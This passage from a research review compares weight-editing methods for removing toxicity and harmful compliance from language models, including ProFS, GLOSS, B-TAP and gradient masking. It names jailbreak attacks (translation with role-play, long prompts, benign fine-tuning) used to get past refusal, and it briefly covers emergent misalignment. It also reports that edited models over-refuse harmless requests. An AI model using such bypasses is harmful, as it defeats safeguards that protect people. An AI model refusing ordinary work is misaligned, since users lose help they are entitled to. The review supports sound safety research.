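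Editing the last ten layers with ProFS reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity by 44%. The reductions were smaller in larger models, at 28% in Mistral 7B, 18% in GPT-J and 6% in OPT 6.7B. Toxic words remain available to an edited model. An edited Mistral could still explain the origin of a common swear word when the team asked, though attention heads may have copied the word from the question.

### Small samples and wrong labels

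ProFS needs very few examples. The table shows GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score after ProFS and after DPO on the same number of pairs.

| Pairs of sentences | ProFS | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.407 | 0.479 |
| 50 | 0.306 | 0.474 |
| 500 | 0.268 | 0.376 |
| 1,000 | 0.266 | 0.376 |

With 50 pairs, ProFS already achieved more than 80% of the reduction it reached with 500. The mathematics of SVD suggests why. If there is one toxic direction and the noise is random, the error in finding it is at most proportional to

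1/√N + 1/√D

where N is the number of pairs and D the number of dimensions. For GPT-2 Medium, this sum is 0.48 with 5 pairs, 0.17 with 50, 0.08 with 500 and 0.06 with 1,000. Most of the improvement comes early, as in the experiment.

ProFS compares less favourably with DPO when DPO has plenty of data. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, which used thousands of pairs, DPO reduced GPT-2 Medium's toxicity by 54%, compared with 44% for ProFS. The two teams used different classifiers, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Still, ProFS seems to have a clear advantage only with small samples.

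ProFS is also almost immune to mislabelled pairs. When Uppaal and colleagues swapped the labels in half of the 500 pairs, the toxicity score after ProFS rose only from 0.268 to 0.282. After DPO it rose from 0.376 to 0.514, which is worse than the original model. Swapping the labels of a pair turns its row t in the matrix into −t. But the directions that SVD finds depend only on

TᵀT = t₁t₁ᵀ + t₂t₂ᵀ + … + t_N t_Nᵀ

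and (−t)(−t)ᵀ equals ttᵀ, so the swap makes no difference. (The small changes in the scores can come from the estimate of μ, which uses the sentences labelled harmless.)

This robustness has a drawback, because ProFS doesn't distinguish the toxic end of a direction from the opposite end. It would make essentially the same edit if someone swapped all the labels. The edit also removes whatever lies at the opposite end, which might include politeness. The argument for robustness doesn't cover every labelling error. A pair that doesn't differ in toxicity adds noise to the matrix, and a pair that differs mainly in subject adds a direction for that subject.

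### Is this a denoised form of DPO?

Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS approximates the first training step of DPO with most of the noise removed. They consider a simplified model in which the probability of token y is proportional to exp(wᵧᵀWx), where wᵧ is the output vector for that token. If w⁺ and w⁻ are the output vectors for the toxic and harmless tokens, the first DPO step away from toxicity changes W in proportion to

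Σ (w⁻x⁻ᵀ − w⁺x⁺ᵀ), summing over all pairs

Under the assumed split, each x⁺ contains toxic directions mixed with frequent words, context and noise. DPO has to average out the noise over many pairs, while SVD extracts the directions the pairs share, which would explain why DPO needs more data.

To test the connection, the team calculated the first DPO gradient G in each layer of GPT-2 Medium and measured how much of it lies in the toxic subspace, using the ratio ‖PG‖/‖G‖. The ratio was well above the level expected for a random matrix, which is about √(2/1,024), or 0.04. Judging by the scale of their plot, it reached at most about 0.45. It was higher in later layers and increased as they used more pairs, which fits the argument.

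So the two methods push in related directions, but a ratio of 0.45 means that only about 20% of the gradient's squared length is inside the subspace. In Uppaal and colleagues' account, the remaining 80% is largely noise. Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of it may be useful, since many neurons contribute to DPO's effect.

The algebra linking ProFS to DPO also has a gap. In the formula for the DPO step, the toxic directions appear in xᵀ, on the input side of W, so the matching edit would be W(I − P), which removes those directions from the matrix's input. ProFS instead uses (I − P)W, which removes them from its output. The two edits are related if the output vectors of toxic tokens lie in the same subspace, as the vocabulary projections suggest, but the derivation doesn't prove this. The comparison also covers only DPO's first step. A complete DPO run leaves the value vectors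 nearly unchanged, whereas ProFS changes them directly.

### How harmless vectors can add up to a toxic one

ProFS removes a direction from every value vector, including those that don't seem toxic. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this in *GloSS over Toxicity*. They ranked GPT-2 Medium's value vectors with a toxicity probe, as Lee and colleagues had, and suppressed the most toxic ones. A revised version, *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026), adds Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. Completely silencing the 500 most toxic vectors lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B.

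The team's explanation is that the remaining vectors can reconstruct the toxic content. Take a stream with two dimensions in which (0, 1) is the toxic axis, and consider the value vectors (1, 0.2) and (−1, 0.2). Each has a cosine of about 0.2 with the toxic axis, so a search for toxic vectors would probably pass over both. But if both neurons fire equally, the layer writes

(1, 0.2) + (−1, 0.2) = (0, 0.4)

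which is purely toxic. Deleting "toxic vectors" leaves this output unchanged because neither vector is on the list. Projecting out the toxic axis turns the vectors into (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their sum is zero.

Many vectors can add up to a toxic direction even if their harmless parts don't cancel exactly. Suppose 100 vectors of length one each have a cosine of 0.1 with the toxic axis and are otherwise unrelated. Their toxic parts all point the same way and add up to a length of 10. Their harmless parts point in different directions and mostly cancel, so they also add up to a length of about 10. The sum therefore has a cosine of about 0.71 with the toxic axis, compared with 0.1 for each vector alone.

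As in Yang and colleagues' results, a vector can also contribute to toxicity when its activation is negative. Duan and colleagues illustrated this by projecting the reversed vectors onto the vocabulary. One "non-toxic" vector in GPT-2 Medium promotes "follow" and "participant" when its activation is positive, and "damn" and "kidding" when it is negative. In another test, they flipped the signs of activations so that the MLP layers pushed away from the probe's direction, which brought toxicity in Qwen3-0.6B close to zero.

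The silencing experiment doesn't prove that reconstruction is the main reason deletion fails. The 500 vectors are about 0.5% of those in GPT-2 Medium, so the next few thousand most toxic ones were still active. Some of the silenced neurons probably had negative activations and so had been reducing toxicity, as Yang and colleagues found. Attention heads may also have supplied toxic content. Each of these explanations is a reason to remove a direction rather than delete neurons, but only reconstruction implies that deleting more toxic neurons wouldn't help.

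### GLOSS: one subspace for all layers

Duan and colleagues think ProFS finds toxic directions unreliably because it treats each layer separately. They used 500 sentence pairs to extract the strongest direction from each layer, then projected it onto the vocabulary. In GPT-2 Medium, several middle layers gave swear words, but the first layer gave words like "Painter" and "proper", and the last two gave single letters and words like "the". They think some layers express toxicity too weakly for the difference between the paired sentences to stand out from the noise.

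GLOSS (Global Toxic Subspace Suppression) is based on the proposal that a model's layers share one toxic subspace. The 2026 version of the method has three steps.

The first step follows ProFS. For each layer, the editor collects the MLP outputs for the paired sentences, subtracts and centres them, and uses SVD to find several candidate directions.

The second step ranks the candidates from all layers together. The editor projects each direction onto the vocabulary, takes its top m tokens, and scores it by the fraction of them that appear on a list of bad words. If 6 of a direction's top 20 tokens are on the list, it scores 0.3. SVD does not determine a direction's sign, so the editor needs to check both v and −v. Otherwise, the ranking can miss a direction whose reverse promotes the toxic words.

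In the third step, the editor keeps only directions whose scores are well above average, by one or two standard deviations in the team's experiments. Many of these are near-duplicates from neighbouring layers, so principal component analysis, which is closely related to SVD, condenses them into a few directions at right angles to one another. These span a subspace that had 5 to 14 dimensions in the six models tested, less than 0.5% of the stream's dimensions in each case. The editor then applies W′ = (I − P)W with the same P in every chosen layer.

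The evidence that the subspace is shared is uneven. Duan and colleagues took the average activation for ordinary text in an early or late layer, added 100 times a toxic direction from a middle layer, and found that the result projected onto toxic words. This was almost certain to happen, because vocabulary projection works the same way at every layer and a large enough addition will always make its own words rank highest. The test therefore doesn't show that the early or late layer uses that direction.

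The comparison of directions between layers is more informative. Some neighbouring layers gave nearly identical toxic directions, with cosines close to 1, while others gave clearly different ones. This supports the idea that layers share a few toxic directions rather than just one.

### The random-subspace control

To check that the choice of directions matters, the team also removed the same number of random directions at right angles to the toxic subspace. In a second test, they used the directions from the paired sentences without the ranking by bad words. The table shows toxicity scores on provocative prompts, with perplexity in brackets.

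| Model | Unedited | GLOSS | GLOSS without ranking | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.471 (11.9) | 0.262 (14.0) | 0.283 (14.3) | 0.473 (14.2) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.452 (10.6) | 0.253 (11.4) | 0.298 (15.2) | 0.462 (13.8) |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.469 (9.7) | 0.214 (10.1) | 0.248 (10.4) | 0.473 (10.3) |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.453 (13.2) | 0.283 (14.3) | 0.304 (14.6) | 0.458 (14.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.427 (9.7) | 0.245 (11.2) | 0.305 (12.5) | 0.413 (12.6) |
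| Gemma 2 9B | 0.424 (15.8) | 0.228 (17.4) | 0.267 (17.7) | 0.414 (17.6) |

Removing random directions hardly changed toxicity in any model, so GLOSS does not work simply by damaging the network. Most studies of individual memories lack this control. Puzzlingly, removing 8 random directions out of 4,096 raised the perplexity of Qwen3 8B from 10.6 to 13.8, more than removing the toxic subspace did, even though it should reduce an average vector's squared length by only 0.2%. A few dimensions with extremely large values might explain this, since even a small error in them could disturb everything else, but the paper doesn't investigate it.

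Without the ranking, GLOSS still achieved 67% to 90% of the full reduction. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the paired sentences, and the word list mainly screens out directions that would harm the model's language or add little to the reduction.

GLOSS gave lower toxicity and lower perplexity than ProFS in all six models, although in Gemma the difference in toxicity was negligible (0.228 against 0.231). It also beat the fine-tuned baselines on these prompts. But it needs more data than ProFS needed for GPT-2 Medium. With 50 pairs, Qwen3 8B's toxicity score fell only from 0.452 to 0.428, and it took 500 pairs to reach 0.253.

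Between 46% and 62% of the original toxicity remained after the edit. An MLP layer edited by GLOSS cannot write to the subspace, so the remaining toxicity must come from attention heads, from layers the team left unedited, or from toxic content outside the subspace. The 5 to 14 directions in MLP outputs therefore don't fully describe toxicity, though they may be the most important ones.

### Model Surgery: moving selected weights along a direction

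Model Surgery, a method from the 2025 NAACL conference on computational linguistics, uses a direction to edit selected weights. As Damirchi and colleagues describe it, the editor trains a linear probe for a behaviour such as toxicity, uses it to select the rows of weight matrices responsible for that behaviour, and then shifts only those rows along the probe's direction.

The effect depends on which matrix the rows come from. If a row is a neuron's key k, adding a multiple α of the probe's direction w changes the input to the neuron from x · k to

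x · (k + αw) = x · k + α(x · w)

Suppose x · k is 0.5 and α is −0.7. In a harmless context where x · w is 0, the neuron's input stays at 0.5. In a toxic context where x · w is 1, it falls to −0.2, and the neuron nearly stops firing. This edit resembles what DPO does to toxic neurons in GPT-2 Medium, but it changes the key instead of the residual stream. Unlike a projection, it leaves the value vector unchanged and acts only when the context already points toward toxicity.

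Damirchi and colleagues see two disadvantages compared with task arithmetic. The editor needs the model's activations to train the probe, and changing only a small fraction of the parameters limits what the edit can add to the model.

### One value, many keys

Supporters of the subspace view agree with the memory view that MLP weights hold much of a model's toxic content, and that an editor can find this content and name the words it promotes. ProFS and GLOSS also remove it without further training. But supporters of the subspace view deny that toxic content consists of separate items that an editor can delete one at a time. A projection affects every context that uses the direction it removes, so it can't remove the link between one nationality and "lazy" without affecting other uses of the word.

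Both views could be right about different parts of the same memory. Suppose 1,000 contexts, each with its own key, all retrieve the same value v. The memory then contains

vk₁ᵀ + vk₂ᵀ + … + vk₁₀₀₀ᵀ

These 1,000 associations all write along a single direction, v. The 5 to 14 dimensions that GLOSS finds describe only the values, so we can't use them to determine how many keys there are or whether an editor could separate them. If v makes "lazy" more likely, one key might represent the name of a nationality and another a Sunday afternoon. Projecting out v removes both associations, and only an edit that uses the keys can remove the first and keep the second.

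## Is harmful behaviour separable from the rest of the model?

An edit can replace fine-tuning only if harmful output depends on weights that the model's other behaviour doesn't need. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looked for such weights one at a time and found a very small set in several chat models. The set was much harder to isolate in most models that had not yet had safety training.

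Their target is harmful compliance, which means giving useful help with a harmful request. This differs from toxic wording, because a guide to identity theft can be polite, and a model can insult someone without helping with anything harmful. The two overlap when a model writes hate speech on request, but a result about one may not hold for the other.

### Scoring and deleting single weights

The team's method is called B-TAP (Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning). It starts from harmful answers, which the team obtained by disabling refusal in each model and giving it 412 harmful requests. For each answer, the loss L is −log P(answer | request). The score of a weight w is

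I(w) = w · ∂L/∂w, averaged over the answers

Setting a weight w to zero changes it by −w, which changes the loss by about −I(w). A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score I(w) of −0.1. Deleting it raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer less likely. A weight of −0.5 with the same gradient has a score of 0.1, and deleting it makes the harmful answer more likely. B-TAP therefore keeps the sign of the score and deletes only weights with strongly negative scores.

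To protect other abilities, the team calculated the same score on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time ignoring the sign. If H(q) is the fraction q of weights that matter most for harmful answers, and B(p) is the fraction p that matter most for ordinary ones, B-TAP deletes the weights that are in H(q) but not in B(p).

In Llama 3.1 8B, q was 0.004% and p was 0.07%. B-TAP deleted between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or at most about 80,000 of Llama's 8 billion. H(q) contains about 320,000 weights, so roughly three quarters or more of the weights that mattered most for harmful answers were also on the protected list. B-TAP deletes only the rest, so its results don't show that everything behind harmful compliance is separable.

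### How much harmful compliance depends on these weights

Orgad and colleagues tested B-TAP on the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B. They used 150 new requests about malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. A classifier called StrongREJECT scored each answer from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and useful its answer was.

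Chat models refuse most such requests, so the team also applied several attacks that get past refusal. The table shows scores before and after deletion for three of them. (The long prompts used a different set of 400 requests.)

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation combined with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
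| Very long prompts | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Some of this improvement could come from more frequent refusal. A harder test disables the weights behind refusal and then pushes the model past any refusal that remains. Llama's score on this test fell from 0.67 to 0.35, and the edited Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. The edited models often produced incoherent text. Deletion therefore damages the ability to produce harmful answers, but about half of that ability survives in Llama.

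The effect depends on which weights are deleted. Deleting the same number of random weights, matched for size and position in the network, changed neither harmful compliance nor general ability. Deleting the next-ranked weights reduced harmful compliance, but less than deleting the top-ranked ones. In Das and colleagues' experiment on toxic memories, by contrast, editing random layers worked better than editing traced ones.

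The same weights also contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Removing weights that the team found using only malware requests reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, even though the team had excluded requests that belonged to both the selection and test categories. This would not happen if the model stored each kind of harm separately.

The weights behind harmful compliance are few but spread across much of the network. Deleting them disabled harmful compliance in Llama only when the deletions covered a range of at least 16 of its 32 blocks, and no range of half the network or less was enough in either Qwen model. By contrast, deleting refusal weights in five to seven consecutive blocks disabled refusal as effectively as deleting them throughout the network.

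As a further control, Orgad and colleagues applied B-TAP to the weights that help answer trivia questions. Factual accuracy and harmful compliance declined roughly in proportion. The team concludes that factual knowledge is not separable in the way harmful compliance is. This is a useful check that B-TAP can't isolate just any ability, but the comparison is somewhat unfair. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and informative answers, so a model that loses facts should also score lower on harmful requests.

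### What the edited models lose and keep

The edited models kept most of their general ability. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 68% to 64% in Llama and from 69% to 65% in Qwen2.5 14B. The largest losses were in following instructions, partly because they refused too often. On harmless questions about personal finance, Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The 14B Qwen model still answered nearly all of these questions, but began with an apology 73% of the time.

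The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them. A judge model rated Llama's explanations 4.6 out of 5 before deletion and 4.2 afterwards, while the 14B Qwen model's rating fell from 5.0 to 3.9. Both edited models refused almost every request for an explanation, so the team had to bypass refusal to obtain these. Llama also wrongly judged 32% of harmless requests to be harmful, up from 2% before deletion. Producing harmful answers and understanding harm are therefore largely, but not entirely, separate abilities.

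Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the deleted behaviour. The recovery was incomplete, since some of the restored answers had the form of a harmful answer but no usable content. But the knowledge behind the answers had evidently survived, so B-TAP is closer to suppression than to erasure.

Orgad and colleagues claim that the deleted weights are necessary for harmful compliance, but not that they are sufficient. When they kept these weights and set all the others to zero, the model collapsed. A few weights can be critical to a behaviour that also depends on most of the network. This may be why deletion can work here even though silencing the 500 most toxic value vectors hardly reduced toxicity in Duan and colleagues' experiment. B-TAP selects weights whose loss disrupts a behaviour, whereas a search for toxic vectors selects weights that resemble toxic content.

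### Separability depends on how the model was trained

The most important result for the dispute comes from comparing models before and after safety training. Orgad and colleagues varied p and q and recorded how far harmful compliance fell for a given loss of accuracy on trivia questions. If harmful behaviour is separable, compliance should fall steeply before accuracy does. The next table gives the largest reduction in harmful compliance with a loss of at most five percentage points in accuracy, using an attack that gets past refusal without disabling it.

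| Model | Reduction in pretrained version (%) | Reduction in chat version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5 | 92.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 93.5 | 96.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 93.4 | 94.0 |

OLMo 3 7B gives a more detailed history because its developers published checkpoints from successive stages of training. The last column of this table shows the results when the team also disabled refusal, which they tested only in the chat versions.

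| OLMo 3 7B after | Reduction, refusal bypassed (%) | Reduction, refusal also disabled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pretraining | 37.1 | not tested |
| Midtraining | 46.4 | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 70.4 | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 98.0 | 83.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1 | 72.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning, deletion appears to work well until refusal is disabled, because the edit mainly made the model refuse more, raising its refusal rate from 46% to 96%. After DPO, deletion damages the harmful answers themselves. With a permitted loss of ten points, the reductions are similar after DPO (94.1%) and reinforcement learning (95.6%), although reinforcement learning looks worse in the last column. The chat version of Mistral, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, resembles the earlier OLMo checkpoint. Its reduction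 falls from 65.5% to 12.2% when refusal is disabled.

Orgad and colleagues infer that safety training concentrates harmful compliance in fewer, more separable weights. If they are right, deleting weights works best in models that have already had safety training, which deletion was meant to replace. Editing a model that has only been pretrained would mean either leaving much of the harm in place or losing a good deal of general ability, so B-TAP would be a supplement to safety training.

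The pretrained Qwen models are an exception. The team points out that these models already refuse or add warnings to 40% to 48% of the requests, which suggests that their pretraining data included examples of refusal. However, OLMo's midtraining checkpoint did so for 45% of requests, and deletion worked much less well there. The models differed in how deletion affected refusal, which rose to 79% and 96% in the two Qwen models but fell to 13% in OLMo. The apparent separability of pretrained Qwen may therefore be mostly refusal, but checking this would require repeating the test with refusal disabled.

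OLMo's stages differ in safety content, but each later checkpoint has also had more training. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could separate these causes. Model size matters too, since harmful compliance was inseparable in the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 but could be removed from the 7B version with significant damage to the rest of the model. Many of the experiments on toxic memories used GPT-2, which is small and had no safety training, so it may be one of the least favourable models for removal.

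Lee and colleagues found that DPO hardly changed the weights, so it is also unclear how it could reorganise a network so much. OLMo's weights may have changed more, because its preference training was part of a full chat-model recipe, while Lee and colleagues trained on a single narrow task. Alternatively, DPO may make harmful answers easier to disrupt without relocating the mechanism that produces them. With refusal disabled, the unedited OLMo model scored 0.64 after DPO and 0.60 before it, so DPO had not simply weakened those answers before the edit.

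### Other attempts to separate harm

In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to stop chat models from giving sexist answers when told to. They paired 25 questions about gender with instructions to answer in either a sexist or a fair way. They then scored each weight by multiplying its size by a measure of how much more active its input was under the sexist instruction, and rescaled the top-scoring 4% of weights in each matrix.

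Across five models, the edit lowered the rate of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. Instructing the unedited models to answer fairly lowered it to 30.2%, and combining the two lowered it to 11.9%. The edit changed 4% of the weights, thousands of times the share that B-TAP changes, though some of those changes probably had no effect, as the team found in a similar experiment on lying. All five models had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't show whether sexist content is separable in models without that tuning.

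The evidence for separability is weaker in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad advice makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that three edits to the weights after such training left the broad misbehaviour in place. Removing a direction while the model was running eliminated only about a third of it. Interventions during training worked better but somewhat reduced the model's abilities.

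Orgad and colleagues were more successful, but they deleted the relevant weights before the harmful fine-tuning rather than after. Their models still learned to give bad medical advice, for example, but this harmful behaviour spread less to other subjects. Deleting the weights used to comply with harmful requests helped only occasionally, so these two kinds of harm seem to rely on different weights. Both papers suggest that preventing a harmful disposition is easier than removing it.

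Researchers also dispute whether safe behaviour has its own weights. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) examined whether searches based on different datasets find the same safety weights, and concluded that safety probably isn't located in separable subspaces or consistently identifiable regions. Some overlap between the weights used for safety and those used for ordinary abilities is expected, because a model has to understand a harmful request before it can refuse it. The paper's conclusion doesn't directly contradict B-TAP, since the weights that produce harmful answers need not be the ones that prevent them. But it makes it risky to assume that a set of weights found with one dataset is the only such set in the model.

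### Adding toxic data to pretraining

If training determines how separable harmful behaviour is, developers could try to make it separable from the start. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by adding toxic text to the pretraining data.

They began with a tiny transformer that had to represent 12 features in a four-dimensional stream, so the features' directions had to overlap. They defined a feature's entanglement as the largest absolute cosine similarity between its direction and that of any other feature. A feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the others, and its entanglement fell as they added examples of it. By analogy, a model that has seen little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction that it also uses for other things.

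The team then trained versions of OLMo-1B on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%. At 25%, linear probes on the model's attention heads detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average, and probes on more of the heads were especially accurate.

The next table compares the model trained on clean data with the one trained on data that was 10% toxic. Steering shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity. Toxicity scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the perplexities are calculated from the losses that Li and colleagues report.

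| Pretraining data and treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | 41.4 | 31.2 | 13.5 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 13.9 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 15.0 |
| 10% toxic, no treatment | 49.5 | 46.1 | 13.7 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 14.2 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 17.3 |
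| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 15.3 |

Training on toxic data makes the untreated model worse but easier to correct. On ToxiGen, weak steering of the model trained on toxic data worked better than strong steering of the clean model, and damaged its language much less. The advantage was less consistent on the prompts from Gehman and colleagues, where medium steering of the toxic-data model and strong steering of the clean one gave similar toxicity at similar perplexity. Toxic training data clearly improved DPO's results on both tests. The benefit of steering began to shrink beyond about 10% toxic data.

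These results concern toxic wording, so they complement Orgad and colleagues' results on compliance. They also show that safety training isn't the only way to make harmful behaviour more separable. But Li and colleagues did not delete any weights, so without the steering, their model is more toxic than one trained on clean data.

### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Another approach chooses where a model will store unwanted knowledge before the model learns it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters so that only 80 MLP dimensions in each of eight layers could learn from 20 words related to virology. After the researchers removed these dimensions and retrained the model on some virology text, its loss was 0.182 higher on weapons-related biology text but only 0.032 higher on general web text.

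*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a project from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, presents a stricter version called selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each block for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as belonging to that subject may update only the reserved weights. For some of the remaining text, the model predicts with the reserved weights set to zero, so it learns to work without them. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

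Labels are never perfect, so the team tested what happens when unwanted text goes unlabelled. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or 144 million tokens. After they removed the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. The reserved weights had already specialised in Spanish, so they absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled text. In tests on models of 8 to 64 million parameters, larger models leaked less into the other weights.

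In a more realistic test, the team removed biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. The method slowed learning of other subjects by about 5% to 6%. The edited model needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology to the level of an ordinary model, as many as a model whose training data had excluded biology and related subjects. A model that had learned biology normally and then had it removed by a standard unlearning method needed only 50 steps.

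In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to the MLP layers for each sensitive subject, so that developers could switch subjects on or off for different users. They scored each model on a subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same loss. With half the data unlabelled, their model scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for a model trained on filtered data. Removal was more thorough in larger models.

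These are the strongest results for removal without later fine-tuning, because the knowledge is in a known place and is hard to restore. But none of the three papers tested toxicity, which may be harder to confine. Spanish and virology have their own vocabulary, whereas a toxic association often links ordinary words, such as a nationality and "lazy". The general weights need to learn both words from harmless text, and only the link between them belongs in the reserved weights. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible when an unwanted ability overlaps heavily with useful ones. The approach also requires training a new model from scratch.

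### An experiment that would settle the dispute

Researchers could test whether removal depends on safety training by making three copies of one pretrained model. They would leave the first unchanged, train the second on preference pairs about safety, and give the third the same amount of preference training on harmless subjects such as writing style. They would then apply the same removal method to all three, tuning it separately for each, and plot the remaining harmful behaviour against the loss of general ability.

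| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Harm is cheap to remove from the untouched copy | Removal can replace safety training |
| Harm is cheap to remove only after training on safety | Removal depends on the training it was meant to replace |
| Harm is cheap to remove after either kind of training | Further training matters, whatever its subject |

The model's pretraining data must contain few examples of refusal, or the model could give the same misleading result as Qwen. The researchers would need to disable refusal in every copy and measure toxic wording separately from harmful compliance. For toxic wording, they should also check whether the edit removes specific associations without affecting harmless uses of the same words.

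Repeating the experiment on a model with weights reserved for toxic text would show whether pretraining can provide the separability that safety training now seems to provide. The researchers should also give this model ordinary safety training before removing the reserved weights, because nearly every model the public uses has had such training, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether it would strengthen or erode the separation.

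## Can a person read what is being removed?

Supporters of removal claim that it has an advantage over training even where both work, because a person can read a component before deciding whether to remove it. An editor might want to check what the component contains, why the method selected it, and what the model will do without it. Lenses and vocabulary projection mainly help with the first check.

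B-TAP, the pruning method of Orgad and colleagues, has a good reason for selecting each weight, since it estimates how much the weight contributes to harmful answers. But nobody can say in words what a single weight of −0.2 means. DART selects each attention head by the words on its list. A person can read those words, but if the list is wrong, the reason for selecting the head is wrong too.

### Lenses can add words of their own

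A trained lens can list words that a component never promoted. Suppose a head writes a vector u whenever a quotation opens, and e_lazy · u is zero, so the head doesn't change the score of "lazy". If the model often produces insults inside quotations, a lens trained to match the model's output will still translate u as "lazy". That is a reasonable prediction of the output, but an editor who subtracts the vector for "lazy" from this head removes something the head didn't add.

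*Counting Circuits* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. It examines Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that answers questions about pictures, and compares two ways of decoding its 784 attention heads while it counts shapes. One is a version of Attention Lens, with a separate translation for each head. The other is the paper's own method, HeadLens, which trains one translation per layer on the combined output of all the heads in that layer, then applies it to what each head individually adds to the residual stream.

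With Attention Lens, a head's top word matched the model's answer 40.5% of the time on average, compared with 15.7% for HeadLens. The separate lenses made nearly every head look involved in counting, but only 43 heads (5.5%) had much effect on it when the researchers intervened on them. Both methods found the same three core heads, and the researchers were testing their own method on a task unrelated to toxicity. Still, the lenses of Sakarvadia and colleagues have the same training target and far more parameters each, so a map of toxic heads made with them may well also make too many heads look involved.

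HeadLens can't describe every important attention head in words. For four of the ten heads with the largest effect on counting, its top word was the right number at most 3% of the time. Some of these heads seem to pass visual information to other parts of the network. Someone choosing which heads to edit by their words would overlook them.

Sakarvadia and colleagues had not tested their lenses for this fault, and *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) still lists such a test as future work.

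The main defence of trained lenses is that a lens trained only to match the model's output can't learn anything the model hasn't computed. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) makes this point about the tuned lens, which has one translation per layer for the whole residual stream. This rules out knowledge from outside the model, but a lens can still attribute to one component what other components computed. The paper also tested the tuned lens on sequences from a random process with known probabilities. The lens's readings of intermediate layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was, so what a lens decodes can differ from what the model outputs.

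Vocabulary projection has no trained parts, so it avoids this problem. Researchers call it the logit lens when they apply it to the residual stream. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) argues that a correct answer from the logit lens means more than one from a probe, because the model later decodes from the same direction. The choice of lens may not always matter. In an exploratory check on 100 prompts, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens and found no significant effect on its results.

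Both methods can miss a component whose effect is indirect. As *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains, a head may write a vector that points toward the answer only after a later MLP layer has transformed it. Such a head gets a low score with either method. To distinguish it from a head that does nothing, researchers have to change its output and check whether the model's answer changes.

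### One vector, two lists

Duan and colleagues showed, by reversing value vectors, that a neuron with a negative activation promotes the words at the bottom of its list rather than the top. An editor who reads only the top may therefore keep a neuron that promotes swear words.

In GPT-2 this effect has a limit, because GELU never returns a value below about −0.17. Llama and Qwen models have no such limit, since they multiply the usual activation by a second number that can have either sign. If k is the neuron's usual key and k′ the key for the second number, the neuron adds

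f(x · k) (x · k′) v

to the stream. Replacing k′ with −k′ and v with −v leaves this product exactly the same. Two models could therefore behave identically on every input and have opposite word lists for the same neuron. In these models, calling a value vector toxic means little unless one also knows which sign its activation usually has.

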